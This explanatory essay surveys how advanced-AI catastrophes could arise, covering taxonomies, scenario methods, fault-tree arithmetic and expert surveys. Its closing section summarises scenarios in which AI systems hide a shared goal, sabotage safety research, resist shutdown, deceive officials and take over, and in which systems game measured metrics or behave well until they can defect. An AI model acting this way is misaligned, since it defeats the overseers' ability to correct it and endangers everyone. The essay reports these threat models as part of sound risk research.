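# How advanced AI accidents and misuse could happen, and what is gained by describing them in detail

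## What counts as a detailed pathway

Researchers, companies and governments have written many accounts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some concern systems that fail or escape human control, and others concern people who use AI to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Hundreds of scientists and public figures have warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Critch and Tsimerman note in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many people ask "But how?" in response to that warning.

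A pathway is an ordered chain of events and conditions that leads from an AI system's existence or release to a stated harm. "AI could wipe us out" is not a pathway because it states a harm without the chain leading to it. A pathway is detailed when it has enough separate steps that a reader can accept some and dispute others.

People who investigate real incidents already work this way. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) traces a "chain of harm" from the system's deployment to the damage in each of more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents. Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour links directly to that damage. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must also specify the pathways by which their model might create a systemic risk.

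### Accident, misuse and structure

An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody responsible for the system intended. A common example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with an AI system, as when criminals used ChatGPT to write malicious software. Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or the interaction of many actors, with no single failure or culprit. For example, if AI made it easy to track an enemy's missile submarines, each side might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed and neither government wanted a war.

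Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Either can occur alone. Engineers may still be able to switch off a misaligned system, and a society may gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many of its decisions, without any AI system resisting control.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), divides accidents by whether the system "knew" it would cause harm. If it knowingly caused harm against the developer's intent, the accident is misalignment. If it did not realise that harm would follow, the accident is a mistake. The paper uses "knew" broadly, to cover any cause that lies in the system or its training, even one the system could not put into words. An accident whose cause lies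 wholly in the system's surroundings is a mistake, as when an assistant tells a joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral. The paper separates the two because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes, whereas a misaligned system calls for the precautions a company would take against an untrustworthy insider.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the case for a structural category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that analysts who think only of accidents and misuse look at the last step in a causal chain, where a system misbehaved or a person did wrong, and so propose remedies only for that step. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which, on one prominent reading, helped cause the First World War.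 Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so any role they played was neither an accident nor misuse.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the cases by asking whether the risk would change much if one person behaved differently, for example if someone deterred the attacker or the engineer took more care. If it would stay about the same, its causes are structural, and as with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. The same question can change how we understand an apparent accident. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make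 the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

The Uber crash is an accident with structural causes, so "structural" may not be a category of risk at all. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author treat it as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. David Krueger (2023) recommends their post as a primer in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, but he opens by claiming that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster) is structural, "like climate change".

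Krueger mainly objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two categories. Krueger thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result. Krueger expects something between the two, because most people are somewhat selfish and, without regulation, some will accept a risk to everyone for a large personal gain.

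Several readers who replied to Krueger understood the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth associated it with industrial disasters in which nobody dealt with a painfully obvious risk. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" is the word that excuses everyone from blame. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to, since newcomers tend to assume that any warning is about deliberate killing. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

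Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of "accident", and a definition can settle that part. If the word means only that nobody responsible intended the harm, the question of blame stays open. Krueger is still right that a two-way split hides degrees of fault. One reader of the *Clarifications* post listed the degrees that lawyers recognise: intent, a known side effect, a known chance of a side effect (recklessness), a chance the person should have known about (negligence), and accident proper. The broad definition counts everything after intent as an accident, so it is worth asking how much the people in charge knew in each case. Hoffmann likewise calls intention a spectrum, and classifies borderline incidents as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent, because outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions.

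In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a future system with broadly human-level abilities or better.) Once AI systems act as agents, misusing one mostly means giving it an instruction to carry out on its own, and what follows looks much as it would if the system had started by itself. Ngo would instead watch for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whether humans or AIs are in charge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a reason to keep the distinction. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle an approach could avoid this. A system that does what its operator wants is a better tool for an operator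 who wants to do harm. If they are right, work that reduces misalignment can make misuse more dangerous, and anyone who merges the two categories will miss this.

### One worry in five forms

People who argue about AI risk often make different kinds of statement without noticing the difference. A threat model is a claim about which source of danger leads to which harm by which mechanism, whether or not it is told as a story. A scenario is one possible course of future events told in order, with actors and usually dates. A forecast predicts an outcome by a deadline, preferably with a probability. A taxonomy sorts possible events into kinds. A bare "p(doom)", slang for probability of doom, is one person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Even specialists use these terms loosely. The AI Alignment Forum's *Threat Models (AI)* entry, for example, defines a threat model as a story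 of how a particular risk plays out, which is close to a scenario.

Our example is an AI agent that damages a power grid. Shah and colleagues illustrate a mistake with a small version of this, in which the agent overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The consultancy Gartner (2026) has published a forecast about much the same concern. The threat model, scenario and percentage below are invented for illustration.

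| Form | The worry in that form |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Utilities train control agents on records from well-kept grids. On a worn grid such an agent goes on minimising cost, loads lines beyond what they can bear, and staff who have lost the habit of running the grid by hand cannot step in before the outage spreads. |
| Scenario | In November 2028 a northern utility hands its control room to an AI agent after a cheap and trouble-free summer. During a cold spell in January the agent sends extra power down a line whose overdue repair appears only in a paper log. The line burns out, neighbouring lines take up its load and fail, and by evening two million homes are dark. |
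| Forecast | Gartner expects that a wrongly configured AI system will, by 2028, have knocked out essential infrastructure in one of the G20 countries. |
| Taxonomy | Under the headings of Shah and colleagues, the outage is a mistake if the agent did not know about the line, misalignment if it knew and went ahead, misuse if an intruder told it to, and structural risk if price competition had driven every utility to cut repairs and staff. |
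| Bare probability of doom | "My p(doom) is 10 per cent." |

An engineer can challenge the threat model's mechanism, for instance by showing that automatic protection would disconnect an overloaded line before it burned. The scenario describes one particular winter, so a mild January 2029 would prove it wrong without counting against the threat model. People will be able to check Gartner's forecast, but it could come true for reasons unrelated to worn lines or grids, and without a probability attached it gives little basis for judging the forecaster. The taxonomy makes no predictions, but it is useful for matching events to remedies, since better maintenance records would do nothing against an intruder. Shah and colleagues warn that their categories overlap, because a misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

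The last row no longer mentions the grid. Two people can agree on a probability of 10 per cent while one is thinking of a man-made plague and the other of an AI system that nobody can switch off. They will not discover that they disagree until each describes a pathway.

### The two halves of a threat model

Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, gives a stricter definition in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. There, a threat model combines a development model, which explains how people arrive at a powerful AI system, with a risk model, which explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe. Both models must be about the same kind of system. The invented threat model for the grid has this structure on a small scale, since its first sentence explains how the agent comes about and its second explains how it does damage.

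Shah gives examples of each half without the other. An old worry in the field is the "utility maximiser", an AI that always picks the plan that scores highest on some fixed goal, and so seeks power, resources and its own survival as means to that goal. Researchers can draw remedies from this risk model, such as milder optimisation or having the system learn its goal from human behaviour. But it doesn't include an account of how anyone would come to build such a machine, so nobody can estimate how likely the danger is. Shah finds deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by reward) and language models both plausible as routes to powerful AI, but until someone adds a mechanism of harm, a safety researcher has nothing to fix.

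Shah's own candidate pathway covers both halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example because of a pandemic. The system adapts by general reasoning and remains as effective as before, but it no longer does what people want. Shah thought the development half was more likely than not. For the other half, Shah could list countermeasures, such as deliberately searching for situations in which the system goes wrong and having it fall back on a safe policy in unfamiliar conditions. Even so, Shah concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either half. *Threat Model Literature Review* finds a similar gap in a familiar argument that AI systems will seek power and end by disempowering humanity. The review says that dividing the argument into separate claims helps people locate their disagreements,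 but that the argument lacks a development model.

### Sorting the worst cases

Critch and Tsimerman offer a taxonomy for the extreme end of the range, which they call omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. The blackout would not qualify. Their first category is unintentional omnicide, in which no intent to kill lay behind the deaths. The other four cover intentional omnicide and are divided by who held the intent: states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI itself. Any omnicide must fit at least one of these five categories, and many would fit several, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each to the first that fits, in the order listed here.

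A war between automated armies illustrates the rule. Two states program their "red lines" into fleets of drones that retaliate without waiting for orders. A minor incursion provokes a reply, the reply crosses another line, and the exchange spreads until almost everyone is dead. Critch and Tsimerman classify this omnicide as intentional, although no leader wanted it and many people would call it an accident. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, by which a killer's intent towards one victim extends to bystanders who also die, and count an omnicide as intentional if it grew out of an intent to kill anybody. The war therefore doesn't fit "unintentional" and goes under "states", the first category in the list that fits. If the AI commanders on both sides had also come to want the enemy population dead and had ignored orders to stand down, the war would fit "AI itself" too, but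 it would stay under "states" because that category comes earlier.

Under the rule, two people who agree on the facts should put a case under the same heading. But the choice of heading then depends partly on the order of the list, and someone looking for a remedy might care more about automatic retaliation than about the hostility that preceded it. The headings also don't match the categories of accident, misuse and structural risk. Critch and Tsimerman classify an AI system's own choice to exterminate humanity as intentional, but it is an accident in the sense defined above if nobody responsible for the system intended it. Their "unintentional" heading also includes structural risk, and their story under it, in which an economy stops growing food because machines have no use for it, has no single failure as its cause.

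Advocates of detailed pathways say that detail lets experts test claims about risk, because specialists can check each step. It also lets more people join an informed debate, because someone who cannot judge a probability of doom can often judge whether a government or a company would behave as described. Finally, it builds shared understanding, so that people who see the same danger know that others see it too and can act together. Critics have two main worries. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, although every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. Publishing a pathway can also do harm, most clearly when it gives an idea to someone who wants to carry it out.

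## How a pathway is built, step by step

Some people build a pathway by writing a history of the future in prose, one period after another, which is good for finding events that nobody had thought of. Others draw it as a diagram, as safety engineers do for a reactor or an aircraft, and then estimate how likely each step is. This makes it easier to see where the sequence could be interrupted and to estimate the probability of the whole pathway.

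### Writing forwards

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* one year at a time. He wanted to avoid working towards an ending chosen in advance, which is how most stories about the future are written. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if everything in that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. At each point he asked what would really happen next. Sometimes every answer seemed implausible, so he took the best one he had and moved on.

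Much of the benefit goes to the writer. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo says that once everyone in his imagined world was talking to chatbots, he had to decide how the chatbots would answer questions about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give a dull official reply, and that users would then demand more personality. He says he would not have thought of this without going year by year. The method needs a writer who knows the relevant trends and has enough time, and Kokotajlo recalls working on his half-time for about two months. It produces a single chain of dated events, which anyone can later compare with what happened.

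AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI, turned this kind of writing into a group exercise whose products are short scenarios called vignettes. In the method described in *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), writers draft a vignette, ask for comments on its realism, revise it in response, and repeat until the criticism subsides. Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021) announced a two-day online session and gave examples of the criticism writers could expect, such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" In another example, a writer whose story had twenty nations promising each other not to build AI agents would have to explain why they promised and how they kept to it. People who did not want to write could come just to criticise.

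AI Impacts wanted to check whether abstract views about AI, both of safe futures and of extinction, have any plausible concrete version. This seems fair to ask of both sides. For example, someone who believes a treaty will keep AI safe should be able to describe what would happen in the treaty's third year.

The rule for when to stop is weaker, because criticism can subside when the critics are tired or share the writer's assumptions, as well as when they are satisfied. AI Impacts also had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so nobody can infer from the vignettes how likely an outcome is. Participants interpreted the task differently, too. Kokotajlo recalls that some, like him, wrote a timeline with dates, while many others described a day in the life of an invented character.

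AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a much larger scenario written forwards. It follows an American and a Chinese company racing to build AI that surpasses humans. Kokotajlo, who directs the project, told Sun that it took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

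When the writers reached the stranger parts of 2027, they stopped to run tabletop exercises, in which participants act for governments, companies or AI systems as a scenario unfolds. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, eight to fourteen people play for four hours, starting when an American company has an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

In one game, players had their AI systems design a working lie detector. Two governments could then agree to a treaty that nobody would otherwise have trusted, because each could question the other's leaders every day about whether they were keeping to it. The president also used the device to test officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had not been thinking about lie detectors until then. The writers considered turning one of the games directly into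 their scenario, but in the end only borrowed ideas.

AI Futures Project says about 25 exercises informed the scenario, although its *About Us* page gives "more than a dozen". More than 100 people commented on the draft. The team spent a couple of months incorporating their comments, while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the prose to make it more engaging.

The writers say they were not aiming for any particular ending. Their first ending, in which humans lose control, was the one that seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to a branching point and wrote a more hopeful ending, which took several attempts. This time they started from the outcome and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. The hopeful branch is therefore a different kind of evidence, because the writers found its route to safety believable but did not reach it by asking at each point what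 would happen next.

The dates need similar care. For 2025 and 2026, the writers mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and they thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. They later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Before publication they considered setting the story about a year later, but decided the rewriting would take too long. A scenario that took this much work is slow to revise, so its dates can lag behind what its writers believe.

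### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers start a pathway with a hazard, which is anything that could cause harm, such as the water behind a dam. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks by naming a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive skills, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. Chin then draws a flowchart for each risk, showing the steps from hazard to harm in an example scenario. Other people had already published several of these scenarios. Laying out the steps makes it easier to see where people could intervene. For cyberattacks, developers can limit the model's skills, defenders can strengthen their systems, and others can prepare to contain the damage.

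A chain that runs from hazard to event to consequence works best for accidents and misuse, where something identifiable sets off the harm, and less well for structural risk. When people gradually lose control to AI, the hazard is AI that can do most kinds of work, which is also what many people want from it. Chin therefore puts most of the remedies late in the chain, such as making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. For geopolitical conflict, Chin writes that any event could be the trigger. That may well be true, but it doesn't give engineers a specific event to prevent.

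Chin's flowcharts cover one scenario per risk and contain no probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that risk modeling needs scenarios to avoid missing whole routes to harm, and estimates to weigh one precaution against another. It also criticizes developers for mostly measuring what their AI models can do. A high score on a hacking test is useful input for a risk model, but it doesn't show who would attack, what they would attack or how much damage they would do.

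Touzet and colleagues review several diagrams that other industries use. The table applies three of them to the blackout from the previous section, in which an AI agent overloads a worn power line.

| Diagram | What the analyst needs | What it produces | For the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | A stated harm and knowledge of what could cause it | The smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the harm | Begin with "the region goes dark" and work backwards to the causes |
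| Event tree | A starting event and a list of the safeguards that should respond | Every outcome from harmless to worst, with probabilities if experts supply them | Begin with "the agent overloads a line" and split the path wherever a safeguard works or fails |
| Bow-tie | A critical event, with its causes and its consequences | One picture of the whole pathway, with the barriers on each side | Put "the line burns out" in the middle, with better repair records on one side and emergency power on the other |

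In a fault tree, the analyst joins causes with AND and OR. Suppose a line overloads if the agent makes a mistake OR an intruder gives it a harmful order, and the region goes dark only if a line overloads AND the automatic protection fails AND the staff do not step in. The blackout can then happen in two ways, one starting with the agent's mistake and the other with the intruder's order. Both require the protection to fail, so a utility that improves its protection guards against accident and misuse together, without first having to decide which is more likely.

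The probabilities are harder to get because advanced AI has little history of accidents to count. Touzet and colleagues therefore suggest asking experts how likely each step is. They recommend training the experts to judge probabilities, choosing a varied panel and following a formal procedure. Experts who are unsure of a single figure can give a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results vary.

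### The arithmetic of steps and pathways

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that a blackout requires five steps:

1. Utilities hand control of the grid to AI agents.
2. An agent overloads a line that is in poor repair.
3. The automatic protection fails to disconnect the line.
4. Staff do not step in quickly enough.
5. Neighbouring lines fail in turn and the region goes dark.

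Give each step a probability of 0.6, on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole chain is then

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, or about 8 per cent.

The whole chain will probably not happen, even though each step is more likely than not. Kokotajlo told Sun that a scenario becomes less likely with each claim the writer adds, and that events are extremely unlikely to follow his own scenario, *AI 2027*, exactly. An event tree also shows near misses. With these numbers, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the first four steps happen and the fifth does not.

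It matters a great deal that these probabilities are conditional, meaning that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that each of the last four steps has a probability of only 0.4 across all utilities, partly because most of them keep experienced staff. A utility that has handed its control room to an AI agent has probably let some of those staff go, so the later steps are more likely there. Someone who overlooked this and multiplied 0.6 by 0.4 four times would get about 1.5 per cent, a fifth of the right answer.

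Treating failures as separate can also overstate the danger. If the first burnt-out line puts everyone on alert, the next failure becomes less likely than usual. But in an example from Touzet and colleagues, the same mistake understates the danger. Phishing attackers send messages that trick people into giving up passwords, and an analyst who treats every attempt as separate will underestimate the threat because attackers learn from their first hundred failures.

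Small changes in the probability of each step also change the result a lot. If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.5, the chance of the blackout is about 3 per cent, and at 0.7 it is about 17 per cent. Few experts could say with confidence which figure is right for a future AI system. If an analyst thinks 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely to be right for all five steps, the chance of the blackout is the average of the two results, about 10 per cent. Using the midpoint of 0.6 for every step gives about 8 per cent, so it is better to run the calculation over the whole range than to multiply best guesses.

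There could be other ways for the region to go dark. Suppose there are eight pathways, each with five steps at 0.6, so that each pathway has a probability of about 0.078. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of the others. The probability that none happens is (1 − 0.078)⁸, or about 0.52, so the probability that at least one happens is about 48 per cent. Proving one of the eight impossible would only lower this to 43 per cent. People who argue about AI risk often miss that finding a flaw in one story does little to show that the danger is small, or that the danger can be serious even though every particular story about it is unlikely.

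But pathways are seldom independent. All eight might begin with utilities handing control to AI agents. In that case the first step either happens for all of them or for none. If it happens, each pathway has four steps left and a probability of 0.6⁴, about 13 per cent, and the probability that at least one of the eight runs to the end is about 67 per cent. We then multiply by 0.6 for the shared step:

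0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.6⁴)⁸] ≈ 0.40, or about 40 per cent.

Each pathway is as likely as before, but the probability of at least one blackout has fallen from 48 to 40 per cent because the blackouts now tend to happen together or not at all. Adding up scenarios without looking for common steps therefore overstates this probability. The shared step is also the best place to intervene, since a rule that kept AI agents out of control rooms would block all eight pathways. It also serves as a warning sign, because the probability of a blackout rises from 40 to 67 per cent once utilities have handed over control.

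### Putting a price on an imagined catastrophe

Analysts can multiply the probabilities of a pathway's steps only if someone has thought of the pathway. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this limit as the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI. They refer to the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing worse can happen than the worst that already has. They divide catastrophes into those observed, those only imagined and those nobody has imagined yet, and they propose a routine for moving events out of the last group.

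Dark speculation is modelled on American terrorism insurance, where insurers have to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack described in detail. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes the story of a catastrophe involving AI. The story sets out who acts, what they do, in what order and in what surroundings. It should also include decisions that, made differently, would have prevented the disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance risks, then estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates for catastrophes that have happened, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts on another story.

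The underwriters judge the story as a whole, so nobody has to put a number on each step. At its simplest, the expected loss is the frequency of the event multiplied by its average cost. To take invented figures, a catastrophe that occurs once in 50 years and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst who studies only past events might still happen to think of this one, and Carpenter and colleagues call the probability of that π. On average the analyst's estimate falls short by

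(1 − π) × frequency × average cost.

If π is a quarter, the shortfall is $1.5 billion a year. The formula measures how much the analyst leaves out, relative to the underwriters, by not speculating. It does not test whether the underwriters' $2 billion was right.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters can't check their estimates against reality, because they never see the losses that the imagined event would have caused. When the model includes such errors, it assumes that they average out to zero, which makes the estimates less precise but no higher or lower overall. This assumption is generous, because a frightening story may push its readers' estimates upward. Carpenter and colleagues separately consider what happens if writers and underwriters are "hyperanxious", in which case an inflated estimate might lead a regulator to delay or prohibit a technology without good reason.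 They also want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should help, since someone who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing is in a poor position to judge how likely it is.

Dark speculation also deliberately excludes slow harms, such as a society gradually coming to depend on AI for its decisions. It covers sudden losses of the kind that insurers pay for, and that dependence might never cause one.

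### Asking for the number directly

Researchers can also skip the story and ask experts for a probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. Experts gave probabilities only for the kinds they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

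MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, has published the survey's questions. Experts first assumed "Business as Usual", in which governments and organisations take no further precautions specific to AI. They were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk between 2025 and 2030, and answered by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They then repeated this, assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

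A harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Harms that are harder to measure, such as a total surveillance state or the worldwide collapse of democracy, could also qualify. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to judge it by the most severe.

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

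Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 18 per cent for the concentration of power. With pragmatic precautions, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12 per cent. The figure for competition between developers or states fell further, from about 17 to 7 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and none fell below 5 per cent.

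Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. With the figures reported here, if the risks overlapped completely, the combined probability could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk. The combined probability depends on which steps the risks share, and nobody can work that out from the percentages.

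Saeri and colleagues note that experts rating the same risk may have pictured different causal pathways to the same level of harm. Within each category, the survey therefore has the same weakness as a bare probability of doom. It is still far more informative, because it separates 24 risks and five levels of harm and let experts explain their answers in writing.

The figures may also be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk who were not chosen for their forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasting in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best generalist forecasters did. Their own experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the averages conceal a wide spread of opinion.

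A direct estimate has an advantage over multiplying steps because an expert can allow for routes to harm that nobody has written down. A total built from pathways covers only those on the list, and experiments have found that people who look at a fault tree tend to overlook what is missing from it. But two experts who give direct estimates of 5 and 30 per cent have no particular step to argue about. It would therefore be useful to have both kinds of estimate for the same harm. If the experts' direct estimate were well above the combined total for all known pathways, either the experts would be too worried or some pathways would be missing, and people could look for the missing ones by trying to write them.

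## How accidents could unfold

Writers who describe how people might lose control of AI disagree about how long it would take and whether any AI system would have to plan it. In some stories, one company's AI deceives the people around it and takes over within a few years. In others, many systems do roughly what their owners ask, and people gradually lose the power to change course. Each story depends most on one assumption, and each has points at which people could still keep control.

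### A takeover in three years

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, humans lose control of an AI system in late 2027 and almost all of them die in 2030. The system belongs to OpenBrain, an invented American company about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The main steps are these:

1. OpenBrain trains its AI mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. It also trains for honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions the training can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest.
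2. By September 2027 the result is Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Together they aim to continue their research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and they give almost no weight to what people want.
3. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. The evidence is circumstantial, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to go on using it.
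4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the company's rules.
5. Agent-5 gives excellent advice to executives, members of Congress and generals, who hand it more and more authority.
6. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.
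7. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace in which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The governments expect it to serve their two countries, but it serves the AIs that designed it.
8. In mid-2030 the successor finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The writers deliberately did not give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many of the people it deals with already want to believe that it is safe. Agent-5 also has to wait, because if it attempted a coup in December 2027, people could probably still switch it off, and it needs them to keep the economy running. *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date for a move against humans because by then AI would have automated enough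 of the economy to survive without them.

The pace of AI research determines the dates in AI 2027, but the same events could take ten years and end the same way. The story depends more on the assumption that ordinary training gives hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 a common, lasting aim, which they pursue in secret. AI 2027 calls this part speculation and says that researchers have reached no consensus about what goals such systems would have. In the scenario, individual copies have no wish to survive, since OpenBrain shuts copies down all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself, much as a company does. If training instead left the copies with a jumble of conflicting habits, Agent-4 might still cheat and flatter, but it would have no common plan to build into its successor.

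The committee's vote is the clearest chance to change the outcome. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and in the scenario's other ending OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The safety team makes a fairly modest request to go back to the weaker Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. The company's leaders are interested but fear that DeepCent would catch up. China later offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American president turns them down because the United States is winning.

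That fear would probably be stronger in a closer race. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it. A company in that position could lose first place by stopping for a few weeks of tests, so a pause would probably need an agreement among all three companies or an order from the government.

### Losing control without a takeover

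Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, described a slower kind of failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure. But reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and whether an argument persuaded someone is easier to measure than whether it helped them find the truth. As AI does more of the work, companies and governments get better at improving the measured results. At first this also improves people's lives. Later, improving those results no longer gets people what they wanted, and they increasingly rely on AI to tell them whether anything is wrong.

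Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. The system first improves street lighting, but later it makes crimes harder to report. The city then adds a survey of how safe residents feel, and the system learns to make them feel safe whether or not they are. Each correction works for a while, so the city may never decide to switch the system off. This example assumes that people cannot improve their measurements as fast as AI learns to satisfy them. Checks that the system has no part in, such as sending people to ask victims directly, could interrupt this process.

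Christiano's essay also describes a more sudden failure. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would behave well as long as good behaviour earned them more influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts society. Some systems stop cooperating, their failures cause other systems to fail, and so much automation fails at once that people cannot recover. The most important assumption is that testing cannot distinguish a well-behaved system from one that is waiting for an opportunity. If that is true, keeping enough people able to run essential services themselves would be a better safeguard than more tests.

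Both parts of the essay assume fairly gradual progress, and Christiano has since become more worried about speed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that he had joined OpenAI's board and shared fears that AI would enter a rapid cycle of self-improvement. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he sees a "meaningful risk" that this will happen "in the very near term".

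Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if AI progress never suddenly accelerates and no AI system seeks power. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep them fairly content. As AI takes over these roles, those reasons weaken. Losing influence over one institution also makes it harder to keep influence over the others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from a strike, and those companies can pay for campaigns against any attempt to restrain them.

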